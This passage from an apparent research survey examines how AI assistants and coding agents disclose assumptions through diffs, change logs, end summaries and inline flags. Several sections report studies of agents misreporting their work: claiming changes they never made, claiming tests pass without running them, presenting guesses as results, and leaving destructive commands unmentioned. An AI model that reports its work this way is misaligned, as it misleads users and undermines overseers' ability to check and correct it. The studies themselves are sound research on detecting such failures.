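It is less clear that reviewers miss more bugs in large changes. In the same data, pull requests with ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, at 35.1%, while the rate was about 60% for those with two or three files and for those with 20 or more. This measure is crude because it counts a file as buggy if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. By this standard, 57% of all the files were buggy. The study is therefore better evidence about where reviewers comment than about what they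 miss.

### How much agents change

Studies differ on whether agents' individual changes are larger than people's. In 391 Java projects, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found a median of 93 changed lines in pull requests written with an agent's support and 52 in other pull requests. The median number of files was three in both groups. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found medians of 90 lines for agents and 88 for people, which is not a significant difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests changed fewer files on average than people's.

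The amount of code to review has grown faster than the size of each change. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) followed two projects that make software for running language models. The typical pull request stayed at around 20 added lines and two files, while the number of merged pull requests rose about twentyfold. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that lines of code per change there rose by 105.9% in one year and changes per developer by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the growth to agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

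A complete diff informs only the people who open it, and many diffs now get little or no human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing when there was any. In the Java projects, developers merged agent-supported pull requests after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the rest. Some of the agent-supported pull requests may have been simple changes that needed little checking.

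### How change logs go wrong

A change log can explain the reasons for changes, which a diff doesn't show. Programmers write a *commit message* for each commit (a saved set of changes) and a description for the whole pull request. For the sales file, a useful message would be "Removed 14 rows that repeat another row's date, customer and amount. I assumed they were duplicates, but the file has no order numbers to confirm it." But the assistant writes this text itself, so it can be incomplete or false.

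Three studies presented at the same conference in April 2026 examined how well agents' messages match their code. All three used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents, but they reached different conclusions.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 agent-written pull requests. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

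score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task part measures whether the description's wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. Scores below 0.61 counted as serious mismatches, and 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored that low.

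Two researchers also judged 600 of the pull requests by hand. In this sample, about 74% of the mismatches the score flagged were real, but it flagged only 55% of the real ones. The true rate may therefore be somewhat above 1.7%, particularly since the researchers counted partly accurate descriptions as matching.

The team sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed a change that it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or unfinished text. The omissions are the bigger worry for assumptions, because a reader can check a claimed change against the diff but has no reason to look for one that the description leaves out.

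Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Developers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 82%. Some of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for labels such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Developers would reject many of those even if the description were accurate. Still, the association between mismatch and lower acceptance remained after the team controlled for the agent, task type and size of the change.

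The other two studies are more favourable to agents. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with code in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people, and found that agents' descriptions matched the code at least as closely as people's did. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents did better than people on commit messages but slightly worse on descriptions of whole pull requests.

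| Study | What it compared | Result for agents | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Description with the size of the change, file types and task | 1.7% seriously mismatched | Not measured |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Description with code, by similarity of meaning | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Commit message with a message that a model generated from the code | 0.72 | 0.68 |
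| Pham and Ghaleb | Description with commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The results differ mainly because the studies used different measures. The similarity scores come from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The description "Handles refunds and adds tests for them" would score as similar to code that handles refunds even if the agent had written no tests. The mismatch score could catch the missing tests because it includes a check on whether any test files changed. Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which flagged 60% of all the pull requests, but only about 8% of its flags in the hand-checked sample were right. They used a different model from the other two teams, but the result suggests that similarity is a poor test of accuracy.

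Pham and Ghaleb's comparison of descriptions with commit messages has a further weakness, because the same agent usually writes both. If the agent falsely claims in both places that it added tests, the texts will agree even though both are wrong.

The samples also differed. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, and developers had rejected most pull requests with a serious mismatch. Only 0.6% of the merged pull requests in the mismatch study had one, too few to have much effect on an average. The results are therefore compatible. Agents' descriptions are usually about the right subject, but a small share mislead the reader.

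None of these measures would detect an undisclosed assumption. The log entry "Removed 14 duplicate rows" matches the diff, but it states as fact the AI's guess that the rows were duplicates.

### Reviewing edits to prose

A diff of prose compares words instead of lines, since one altered word would otherwise mark a whole paragraph as changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor that works this way. When the user asks for a revision, a language model proposes small edits, and the editor shows deleted words in red and new ones in green inside the document. The user accepts or dismisses each edit. In the paper's survey of 64 office workers, 17% said they sometimes copied a chatbot's entire new version into their document.

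InkSync also requires the model to label every edit that adds information. The editor puts a warning on these edits and offers search queries for checking them. Later, someone can open an audit view that highlights all the text that came from the model. To apply the label, the model only has to detect that the user didn't supply the information, not judge whether it is true. When the researchers checked 200 edits by hand, they agreed with the label 97.5% of the time.

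To test the warnings, the team had 35 people tailor emails for a fictional travel agency and instructed the model to put subtle factual errors in about half its replies.

| | Without warnings | With warnings and search queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested per session | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted per session | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

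When participants also audited the edits later, they rejected or caught 73% of the inaccurate ones. The paper's introduction says the warnings cut accepted errors by 44%, but these figures show a drop of about a quarter. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because participants appear to have done the task without warnings first.

Each check took an average of 44 seconds, about seven times the reading time per statement in the sales example. A web search can show whether a hotel exists, but not whether the user wanted to recommend hotels. For an assumption about the user's wishes, a choice between the two options would serve the same purpose as the search button.

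Later work suggests that showing edits separately isn't enough to make people examine them. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had written. Four were sound and four had planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Of the students who could accept or reject all eight suggestions at once, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately.

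Asking for reasons made more difference. Students who had to write a short justification for each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only made the choice. They accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% and 81%). Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time rose from two minutes to nearly five. Many of the justifications were shallow, such as "worth adding". An assistant could reasonably ask for this much effort on one or two important assumptions, but not on every edit.

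People seem to prefer seeing changes piece by piece. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), participants tried a tool that showed each proposed change with a reason, and Canvas, an editor that applied the AI's changes directly. Eight expressed doubts about letting Canvas change a document. One said that with Canvas "you may not notice there's a part that should or shouldn't be changed". These comments show that participants felt uneasy, but they don't measure how many errors participants missed.

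### Grouping changes by assumption

A designer can combine a diff's completeness with a change log's reasons by placing each change under the assumption that caused it. For the sales file, the display could look like this:

| Assumption | Changes |
|---|---|
| "Last quarter" means July to September | New table; no existing line changed |
| Sales are net of refunds | One formula altered |
| The 14 repeated rows are duplicates | 14 rows deleted |
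| No assumption given | None |

The assistant writes the left-hand column, and a program fills in the right-hand one from the diff. The program also uses the last row to list any changes the assistant has not explained, so every change appears in the table. The choice of quarter gets a line even though it changed nothing. The user can start with the most important assumption instead of the highest row number.

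Tools for *commit untangling*, which split a mixed set of code changes into coherent groups, already do part of this. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that reviewers are more likely to miss a critical change when a pull request mixes unrelated ones. *Atomizer* (2026) groups changes by their inferred purpose. In its main example, a programmer had fixed a compiler warning and corrected a mistyped function name in neighbouring code. Methods based on code structure group these unrelated changes together. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) has an agent divide a large change into an ordered series of commits and checks that the program still runs as they are applied. These tools group changes by task, so they would need a further step to identify the assumptions behind those changes.

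Meta uses a related combination in ARCTIC, a system described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026). ARCTIC infers what a developer wanted from the conversation with the agent. It separately summarises the code without reading the agent's description, then scores the gap between the inferred intent and the summary from 0 to 100. The score rises with unmet goals and with harmful changes that nobody requested. ARCTIC also ranks the parts of the diff that most need a person's attention.

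Developers who saw the score reduced the gap by 5.76 points more in their next version than those who did not. Those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful anyway. The ranking is still weak. For 208 changes with a known problem, one of the top five findings pointed to the right place 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Meta's earlier reviewer. A developer who read only the highlighted parts would miss most of the problems.

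A low score also doesn't mean the agent made no important assumptions. When the developer with the page of memes asked for pagination and got infinite scroll, a system like this could count the goal as met. ARCTIC is better suited to finding departures from a request than choices the request allowed.

Grouping changes by assumption requires matching each change to the right assumption, and AssumptionMiner's links to lines of code were often wrong. A single change can also rest on several assumptions. The new total in the sales file is correct only if the user wanted net sales and the deleted rows were duplicates, so the display might have to list the change under both assumptions. A user who doubts the grouping should be able to switch to the ordinary diff, which shows the same changes in file order.

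## Summaries at the end of a response

Someone who asked for a sales table will probably read the end summary rather than open a diff. Many programmers do the same. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a developer who hands over a task, steps away and returns to a message. It cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. People are more likely to rely on the summary after a long task, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that some runs last for hours. Some applications also hide the progress messages once the work is finished, so OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6.2 to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work.

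Unlike a diff, the end summary contains only what the assistant chooses to write. The assistant can therefore put an assumption such as "July to September" in the first line, but the user has to rely on it to get the facts right and to include the ones that matter.

### How much of the work the summary covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with their actions in 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The agent's software logs each call automatically, so the agent does not write that record. A language model split each final message into claims, such as "all tests pass". Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one logged action, and a model handled the claims that the rules couldn't place. The omission score is the share of actions left without a claim:

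omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, agents left out an average of 90.6% of their actions, mentioning about one in eleven. The researchers also gave a model only the final message and asked it to list the types of action implied, such as reading a file or running a command. These lists had an average F1 of 0.202 against the real log, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

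Both figures depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median message four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all 14 files", so four claims can match at most 7% of the actions. A flawless list of four actions would have an F1 of only 0.127 against a log of 59, and the median in the study was 0.143. The figures therefore mainly reflect that agents write short summaries of long jobs. The more useful finding is that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't treat an incomplete summary as a warning sign.

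### Drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and on average they abandoned 28% of its steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final message describes the plan or the work. They measured how much of the message's sequence of actions appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted how much appeared in the same order in the log of the work. A positive result means the message resembles the plan more closely than it resembles the log.

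Across 2,327 sessions, the median result was exactly zero and 38.7% were positive. Results were higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. After the largest departures, the typical message resembled the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

The definition guarantees part of this pattern. The result can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if it carries out every planned step in order, any sequence in the plan also occurs in the log. The positive results are still informative, because a log is usually much longer than a plan and has more chances to match. The researchers don't infer any intent to mislead, and the measure covers the type and order of actions, not whether the stated outcomes are true.

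Drift could affect the sales table if the assistant announced that it would use fiscal quarters, found no fiscal calendar in the file and switched to calendar quarters. A summary based on the original plan would then name the wrong kind of quarter.

### Claims that the record doesn't support

The same pipeline also judged whether the log supported each claim, and it marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure because the model's verdicts failed a check against human coding. They hand-coded 99 claims on which the model had reached a verdict, without seeing its answers. The model judged 67% of these claims supported, compared with 36% in the human coding. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

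One claim, "All tests pass", was rejected by hand because the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. The omission score still holds despite the failed check, since a lenient model can only make agents appear to have mentioned more than they did. Plan extraction passed its own check, with an F1 of 0.814. A product team that uses a model to grade its assistant's summaries should run a similar check, because its grader may be just as lenient.

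Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people compare 435 reports from SWE-chat with the record of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, taken from episodes that Tang and colleagues labelled inaccurate self-reporting, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The agent had often made real edits and run real checks. In one session, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. It reported its guess about what that line meant, "All clean," as if it were a result, but a later check found a formatting error.

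Outright false reports of completion seem rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small tasks with a tempting shortcut that looked like finished work. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice.

### Omitted actions and omitted assumptions

An agent can mention one action in eleven and still disclose every assumption that matters. Suppose the assistant takes 59 steps to produce the sales table and writes one line each about the quarter, the refunds and the deleted rows. If each line matches one action, the omission score is 0.949, equal to the study's median, but the user has learned about all three consequential choices.

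Conversely, a summary can get a better score without revealing an important assumption. "I read the file, filtered the orders by date, adjusted for refunds, removed 14 rows and built the table" mentions five actions, but the user still wouldn't know which months the table covers. Many assumptions have no action of their own to report. The choice of a calendar quarter appears only as a pair of dates in a filter command, and a decision to leave something alone doesn't appear in the log.

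The omission score also gives every action the same weight. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and omitting one of those can be worse than omitting hundreds of file reads. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* includes a narrower count that suits a designer better, the number of runs in which an agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

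### What a reader can learn from the reports

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to measuring missing assumptions because they tested for facts rather than actions. In their study, called CTXGAP, agents worked on 37 repairs to open-source Python projects. The instructions came in four stages: investigate the problem, fix it, run tests and report the results, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model extracted facts from the full record, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its commands, and wrote questions about a sample of them. Models then answered 4,799 questions using different parts of the record:

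| Material available | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal window | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | – | 93.6% |

Agents could therefore supply most of the missing facts on request, but had left them out of their reports. Users can't easily get these facts by asking, since they would have to know what to ask about. The questions were also specific, so the 93.6% doesn't show that an agent would do as well if asked, "What did you assume?"

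The figure for the latest report is the most relevant to end summaries. It is low partly because many questions concerned earlier stages. But a user who reads only the closing message also misses the earlier reports, so that message has to repeat any earlier assumption that still affects the result.

Readers of the reports scored lower than readers of the full record even when the final code passed hidden tests. At the end of the 30 such tasks, the scores were 57.1% and 91.9%. The agents had just followed an instruction to assess the remaining risk, which should have encouraged disclosure.

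Many of the missing facts could have been unimportant, so the team had two models, with no human judges, label 200 questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor. Among the 125 scored questions that both models labeled relevant, the gap was still 36.1 points. The gap was larger for the questions they labeled irrelevant, at about 50 points, which suggests that agents do select for relevance. The evidence is weak, because under one model's labels the relevant questions had the larger gap when the researchers weighted the sample to match the full set.

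The team also simulated a supervisor with a model that wrote the next instruction to the agent. The instruction changed in 71.8% of cases when the model received a missing fact, compared with 52.5% when it received a reminder of a fact it already had. Only one of the seven instructions the researchers inspected by hand explicitly addressed the new fact, so the result is modest evidence that disclosure improves supervision.

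On the 102 questions about facts that the extracting model had classed as assumptions, the agents' own answers scored 38.4 points higher than answers based on the reports. The gap across all questions was 41.6 points, so in this small sample the agents reported their assumptions about as incompletely as everything else.

One model, HY4-preview, extracted the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. The result doesn't seem to depend on that model, since the gap was 39.8 points when a DeepSeek model did all of this instead. But every reader was a model, and a developer who knows the project might infer more from a short report, or might skim it and take in less.

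The team's main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's fix relied on a method that some sites' custom user classes might lack. On such a site, a person who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent worked this out during its analysis but did not convey it in its reports. A model that read the reports failed in three attempts to explain the risk, while a model with the full record succeeded every time. The assumption is consequential because the code is right only if every user class has the method, and the site's owner might not learn of the problem until visitors saw errors.

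### Mentioning a fact is not enough

Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. With the sample weighted to represent the whole set, one person attributed 55.4% of the loss to facts that a report mentioned without enough detail, and the other attributed 59.2%. They attributed 42.1% and 33.7%, respectively, to facts that the report never mentioned. The uncertainty ranges for the larger category include 50%, so it may not be a majority. In one case, the report mentioned a test with a fake copy of psql, a database program, but did not name the two scripts the agent had written for the test or explain what each did.

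Xu and colleagues then added text to the reports for 99 facts of this kind. Adding only a related mention changed the score by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The score was 18.9 points higher when they added evidence from the record than when they added the mention.

The gain from evidence is less surprising than it looks, because the team knew the correct answer when they chose the evidence, and some of the evidence nearly repeated it. Without the 11 additions that overlapped most with the answer, the gain falls to 13.8 points. The added evidence and the bare mentions also differed in length. The failure of bare mentions is more useful to a designer. If an assistant writes "adjusted for refunds", its summary would pass a check for any mention of refunds, but the user still wouldn't know whether the table shows gross or net sales.

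### Rewriting a summary or adding to it

The researchers also tried to improve the reports, and two of their experiments appear to conflict. In the first, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length. A plain rewrite raised the score from 67.2% to 75.5%, and a rewrite aimed at the kinds of fact that reports tend to lack raised it to 75.7%. The 0.2-point difference is well within the margin of error.

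In the second experiment, the original reports stayed in place and a model added a further summary. The plain version was a general summary of progress, the structured version followed fixed headings, and the targeted version gave priority to failures, facts, progress and the state of the working environment. The "hard facts" in the table are those that readers had missed and could not infer from the original reports:

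| Added summary | Length (plain = 1) | Score on hard facts | Score on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7% | 51.2% |
| Plain | 1.0 | 3.1% | 51.8% |
| Targeted, short | 0.9 | 11.0% | 56.4% |
| Structured | 2.0 | 28.1% | 59.7% |
| Targeted, full | 3.6 | 60.2% | 68.6% |

Most of the targeted summary's large gain came with its extra length. When the team limited it to the plain summary's length, its score on hard facts fell from 60.2% to 11.0%. The remaining advantage partly reflects a weak baseline, because a plain summary added to an existing report seems mostly to repeat it. A rewrite can drop old material to make room for new facts, and a plain rewrite based on the full record already did this well. The large gain also applies only to hard facts. When the team trimmed the added summaries to nearly equal lengths and counted all the facts, targeting raised the score by 2.4 points.

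If the closing message has a fixed length, a designer should first have the model rewrite it from the whole record, which gained about eight points in this experiment. The designer can add a list of priority topics later. Because the rewriting was a separate step, the experiment doesn't show that an agent would write as well on its own at the end of a long task.

The case for longer summaries is weaker than the table suggests. A model reads the last line of a long message about as readily as the first, so each added fact can raise its score. A person, however, may skip a message that is several times longer, or give each line less attention.

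### What a useful line contains

A line about an assumption must state the choice precisely enough for the user to compare it with what they wanted. If "July to September" is wrong, the user will notice, while "last quarter" only repeats the request. The line should also name the alternative, so that the user realises there was another option, and state the effect on the result, so that they can judge whether the difference is worth correcting. Finally, it should give a user who disagrees a quick way to change the choice.

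Suppose the assistant has calculated the sales totals both ways for each of the three important assumptions. With invented figures, its lines could look like this:

| Assumption | Weak line | Useful line |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter | "Filtered the orders by date." | "Totals cover July to September. For a fiscal quarter of August to October, North would lead instead of West. Reply 'fiscal' to switch." |
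| Net of refunds | "Adjusted for refunds." | "I subtracted refunds, which lowers the total by 6%. Reply 'gross' for totals before refunds." |
| 14 deleted rows | "Removed 14 duplicates." | "I deleted 14 rows that repeat another row's date, customer and amount, but without order numbers I can't confirm that they are duplicates. Keeping them would add $1,900. Reply 'restore' to bring them back." |

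The first two weak lines are accurate, and both would count as mentions of an action. The third presents a guess as a fact. The useful lines total 72 words, which take about 18 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, or six seconds per statement, as in the earlier estimates.

A line can leave out the alternative when the assumption already implies it, as "I subtracted refunds" does. If the calendar and fiscal quarters give nearly the same totals, "July to September; the fiscal quarter gives the same ranking" is enough. But the assistant has to calculate the effect before describing it. If it writes "this barely changes the totals" without trying the alternative, the claim is unsupported and the reader can't tell that it is a guess.

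Yang and colleagues recommend that claims about completed work name the item concerned, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In one session, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The researchers would have the agent report the result of the limited test and add that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The line about the 14 rows similarly gives the evidence for duplicates and what the assistant couldn't confirm. Yang and colleagues present this as a design proposal and have not tested its effect on readers.

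### Order, length and developers' instructions

An agent should order the lines of its summary by their value to the user, with the quarter first, then the refunds, then the deleted rows. If it recounts its work in the order it happened, it may start with the deleted rows, because it cleaned the data first. The lines should come directly after the table and before any account of the steps, since a user who has the totals may stop reading there. The evidence for this is indirect. CTXGAP used models as readers, so it can't show where people stop, but code reviewers in an earlier experiment found one type of bug more often when its file came first.

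Published instructions for coding agents agree on putting important things first, but they differ on whether to include assumptions. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has a starter prompt for an earlier coding model, gpt-5.3-codex, that calls for a very concise closing message beginning with a quick explanation of the change. Lists should have four to six points, ordered by importance, and the agent should add verification steps if it couldn't do something. The prompt also tells the agent to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions, but its rules for the closing message don't require the agent to report them. Only code reviews have a place for "open questions or assumptions", after the findings. An agent could follow all of these rules for the sales table without mentioning the calendar quarter.

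OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 includes a prompt that tells the model to flag any assumptions or decisions it makes. Other prompts ask for the key points first and for a final answer that makes sense without the earlier progress messages. The guide also warns that the model can carry shorthand from its reasoning into the answer, so a user might see a label like "net basis" without an explanation. The guide gives no method for choosing which assumptions to flag when the model has made dozens.

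Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that the latest models might skip detailed summaries for efficiency, so a developer may have to ask for one. Its sample instruction requests "a quick summary of the work you've done", which invites a list of actions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes another problem, where the final message covers only the last step of a long task. For the sales table, the assistant chose the quarter at the start, so a final message that covered only the last step, which might be formatting, would omit that choice.

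A developer could address these problems with an instruction such as: "Start with the result. Then list up to three choices that my request left open, that change the result, and that I could not see by looking at the result. Include choices from earlier steps. For each one, state the alternative, the effect you measured, and how I can switch." This wording is untested, but Mitsui's reviews offer some support for asking about open choices rather than completed work. In those reviews, a model found the open decision far more reliably when asked about the task description than when asked about the finished program.

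## Flags placed at the point where an assumption applies

A user who stops reading at the end of the sales table never reaches the lines below it. An inline flag avoids this because it sits inside the table. A complete flag gives the reading that the assistant chose, names the alternatives and offers a way to switch. With invented totals, the assistant's reply could look like this:

```
Sales by region, July to September  [switch to August to October]

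Region    Sales, net of refunds  [switch to gross]
East      $21,400
North     $30,100
South     $18,700
West      $31,600

14 repeated rows deleted as likely duplicates  [restore]
```

If the user clicks the first switch, the assistant recalculates the totals and changes the heading to match. The flags take 22 words, compared with 72 for the useful lines in the end summary. They leave out the fact that North would lead in the fiscal quarter, but the user can find that out with one click.

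Simpler flags leave out the switch. In a report, the assistant can attach a margin note to a sentence, and in a program it can write a comment, which is text that the computer ignores. The user then has to make any change by hand. An assistant that writes a program to produce the sales table can make this easier by turning each assumption into a setting:

```
QUARTER = "calendar"   # "fiscal" would cover August to October
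REFUNDS = "subtract"   # "ignore" would give gross sales
```

A programmer can now change the reading by editing one word, as long as the rest of the program uses these settings.

### Confirmation over the telephone

Designers of telephone information services faced a similar problem in the 1990s, because their systems often misrecognized what callers said. A system could use an *explicit confirmation*, such as "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?", and wait for a yes or no. It could also use an *implicit confirmation*, which repeats the assumed value inside the next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" A caller who is going to Amsterdam just gives a time, so the check takes no extra turn. This is a spoken version of the inline flag, though it doesn't include alternatives.

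Implicit confirmation works less well when the system is wrong. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) studied 120 calls by 20 people to two Dutch train timetable systems. One caller asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver and heard, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" To correct this, the caller has to contradict part of the question as well as answer it. Callers used an average of 7.1 words after an implicit confirmation that contained an error and 3.2 after a correct one. For explicit confirmations, the averages were 3.4 and 1.7.

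Some of the errors came from the systems' assumption that callers wanted to travel the same day. Callers reacted to these much as they did to misheard names. The analysis included only 29 faulty implicit confirmations. The researchers had also removed the cases in which a caller accepted a wrong result, so the analysis shows how people correct an error but not how often they leave one uncorrected.

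An experiment in the United States compared whole styles of conversation. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, analysed 152 conversations between 39 students and TOOT, a telephone service for train information. All figures except satisfaction are averages per task:

| | Explicit confirmation, system leads | Implicit confirmation, either side leads | No confirmation, user leads |
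|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 13.4 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| Turns the system misheard | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrections by the user | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Corrections the system misheard | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| User satisfaction (out of 40) | 31.25 | 24 | 22.1 |

Implicit confirmation needed the fewest turns, but users were happier with explicit confirmation. The confirmation itself may have had little to do with this, because the explicit version also always led the conversation with specific questions, which probably made the answers easier to recognise.

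TOOT's speech recognizer got about 70% of users' corrections wrong in the implicit version and 23% in the explicit one, so many users had to correct the same thing again. A text assistant avoids this part of the problem if it flags the assumption on screen and lets users correct it by clicking on a menu, which needs no speech recognition.

The user still has to notice the mistake. *Confirmation strategies to improve correction rates in a telephonic inquiry dialogue system* (Lavelle, de Calmés and Pérennou, 1999) describes a railway service that used implicit confirmation as widely as possible. Callers seldom rejected what the system had assumed, which is reassuring only if it was nearly always right. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of speech applications, warns that users may miss an error, be unsure how to correct it, or be reluctant to try. It recommends implicit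 confirmation when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm, and an explicit question before an action that the application can't undo.

In *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when the system made no errors, and explicit confirmation when it made one. A designer can't know in advance whether an error will occur. Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation, switching to explicit confirmation at the first sign of a problem, and switching back once the problem is resolved. A text assistant could do the same by using small flags until the user corrects one, then asking directly about the next doubtful choice.

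### Menus of readings on a screen

Wolfram|Alpha, a website that calculates answers to typed questions, shows its assumptions just above the results. Its *Full Results API*, a manual for software developers, gives the example of the query "pi". The site assumes the user means the mathematical constant and offers five other readings, including a movie. Clicking one sends the query again with that reading. For "12/5/1999", the site assumes the month comes first and offers to put the day first instead.

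The manual lists 22 types of assumption, such as whether "m" means metres or minutes and which of several stations should supply the tides for Seattle. Engineers could prepare wording and alternatives for each type in advance. A language model also makes assumptions that nobody has catalogued, so it has to produce the alternatives itself and may miss the one the user wants.

*DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) puts the choices closer to the ambiguous words. The system draws a chart from a typed request, using the interpretation it ranks highest, and shows below the request a menu for each ambiguous word. In "show me medals for hockey and skating by country", it finds three such words. "Medals" could mean the total or separate counts of gold, silver and bronze, "hockey" could mean ice hockey or field hockey, and "skating" could mean any of three sports. Other menus beside the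 chart control its design, such as the chart type and colours.

Menus save space because each one lists the meanings of a single word, so the combinations don't have to be listed. If each of three words has two meanings, there are eight possible interpretations, but three short menus cover them all. When the user makes a choice in one menu, DataTone removes the options that no longer fit from the others.

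DataTone also uses past choices to set its defaults. Each reading starts with a default score, and each earlier use adds 0.5 times a measure of how recent it was. Suppose ice hockey starts at 0.9 and field hockey at 0.8. If the user has just chosen field hockey, and the most recent choice counts as 1, its score rises to 1.3 and it becomes the default. DataTone also treats leaving a menu unchanged as a weaker form of agreement. This is risky because a user who overlooks a wrong reading makes the system more likely to repeat it.

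Gao and colleagues tested DataTone with 16 people, who also used IBM's Watson Analytics. Watson responded to a request with a list of questions it could answer, and users could adjust the resulting chart. In ten minutes with each system, participants tried to make charts that demonstrated given facts, for example that North Dakota has the fewest people without jobs:

| | DataTone | Watson Analytics |
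|---|---|---|
| Facts attempted, average | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Facts completed correctly, average | 5.43 | 2.00 |
| Participants who preferred it | 14 | 2 |

On average, participants used the menus for ambiguous words six times and the design menus seven times. Only one person used neither. One participant wasn't worried about phrasing a request precisely "since it was easy to correct mistakes".

The two systems differed in many other ways, so we can't attribute the faster work to the menus alone. The researchers had also told participants what fact their chart should demonstrate, so participants knew what a correct chart would show. In ordinary work the user doesn't know the answer, which makes a wrong reading harder to spot. The study is good evidence that people can use such menus to fix a mistake they have noticed, but weaker evidence that the menus help them notice it.

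### Current tools built on language models

Much of the recent research concerns tools that turn an ordinary question into a database query. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes one that gives each ambiguity in a question a multiple-choice menu. The menus look like DataTone's, but the user has to settle every ambiguity before the tool writes the query. In the sales example, the 80% of users who want the calendar quarter would have to answer a question about it to get the table they would have received anyway. With a flag, they can carry on reading.

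*PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes a visual interface that shows which decisions a database question leaves open and lets the user settle the most informative ones. The interface also records what changed at each turn. In tests on a set of ambiguous questions, the method reduced uncertainty about what the user meant in fewer turns than the alternatives. Flags could use the same approach. If a request leaves ten choices open, a menu for the one that rules out the most interpretations should get more space than the other nine.

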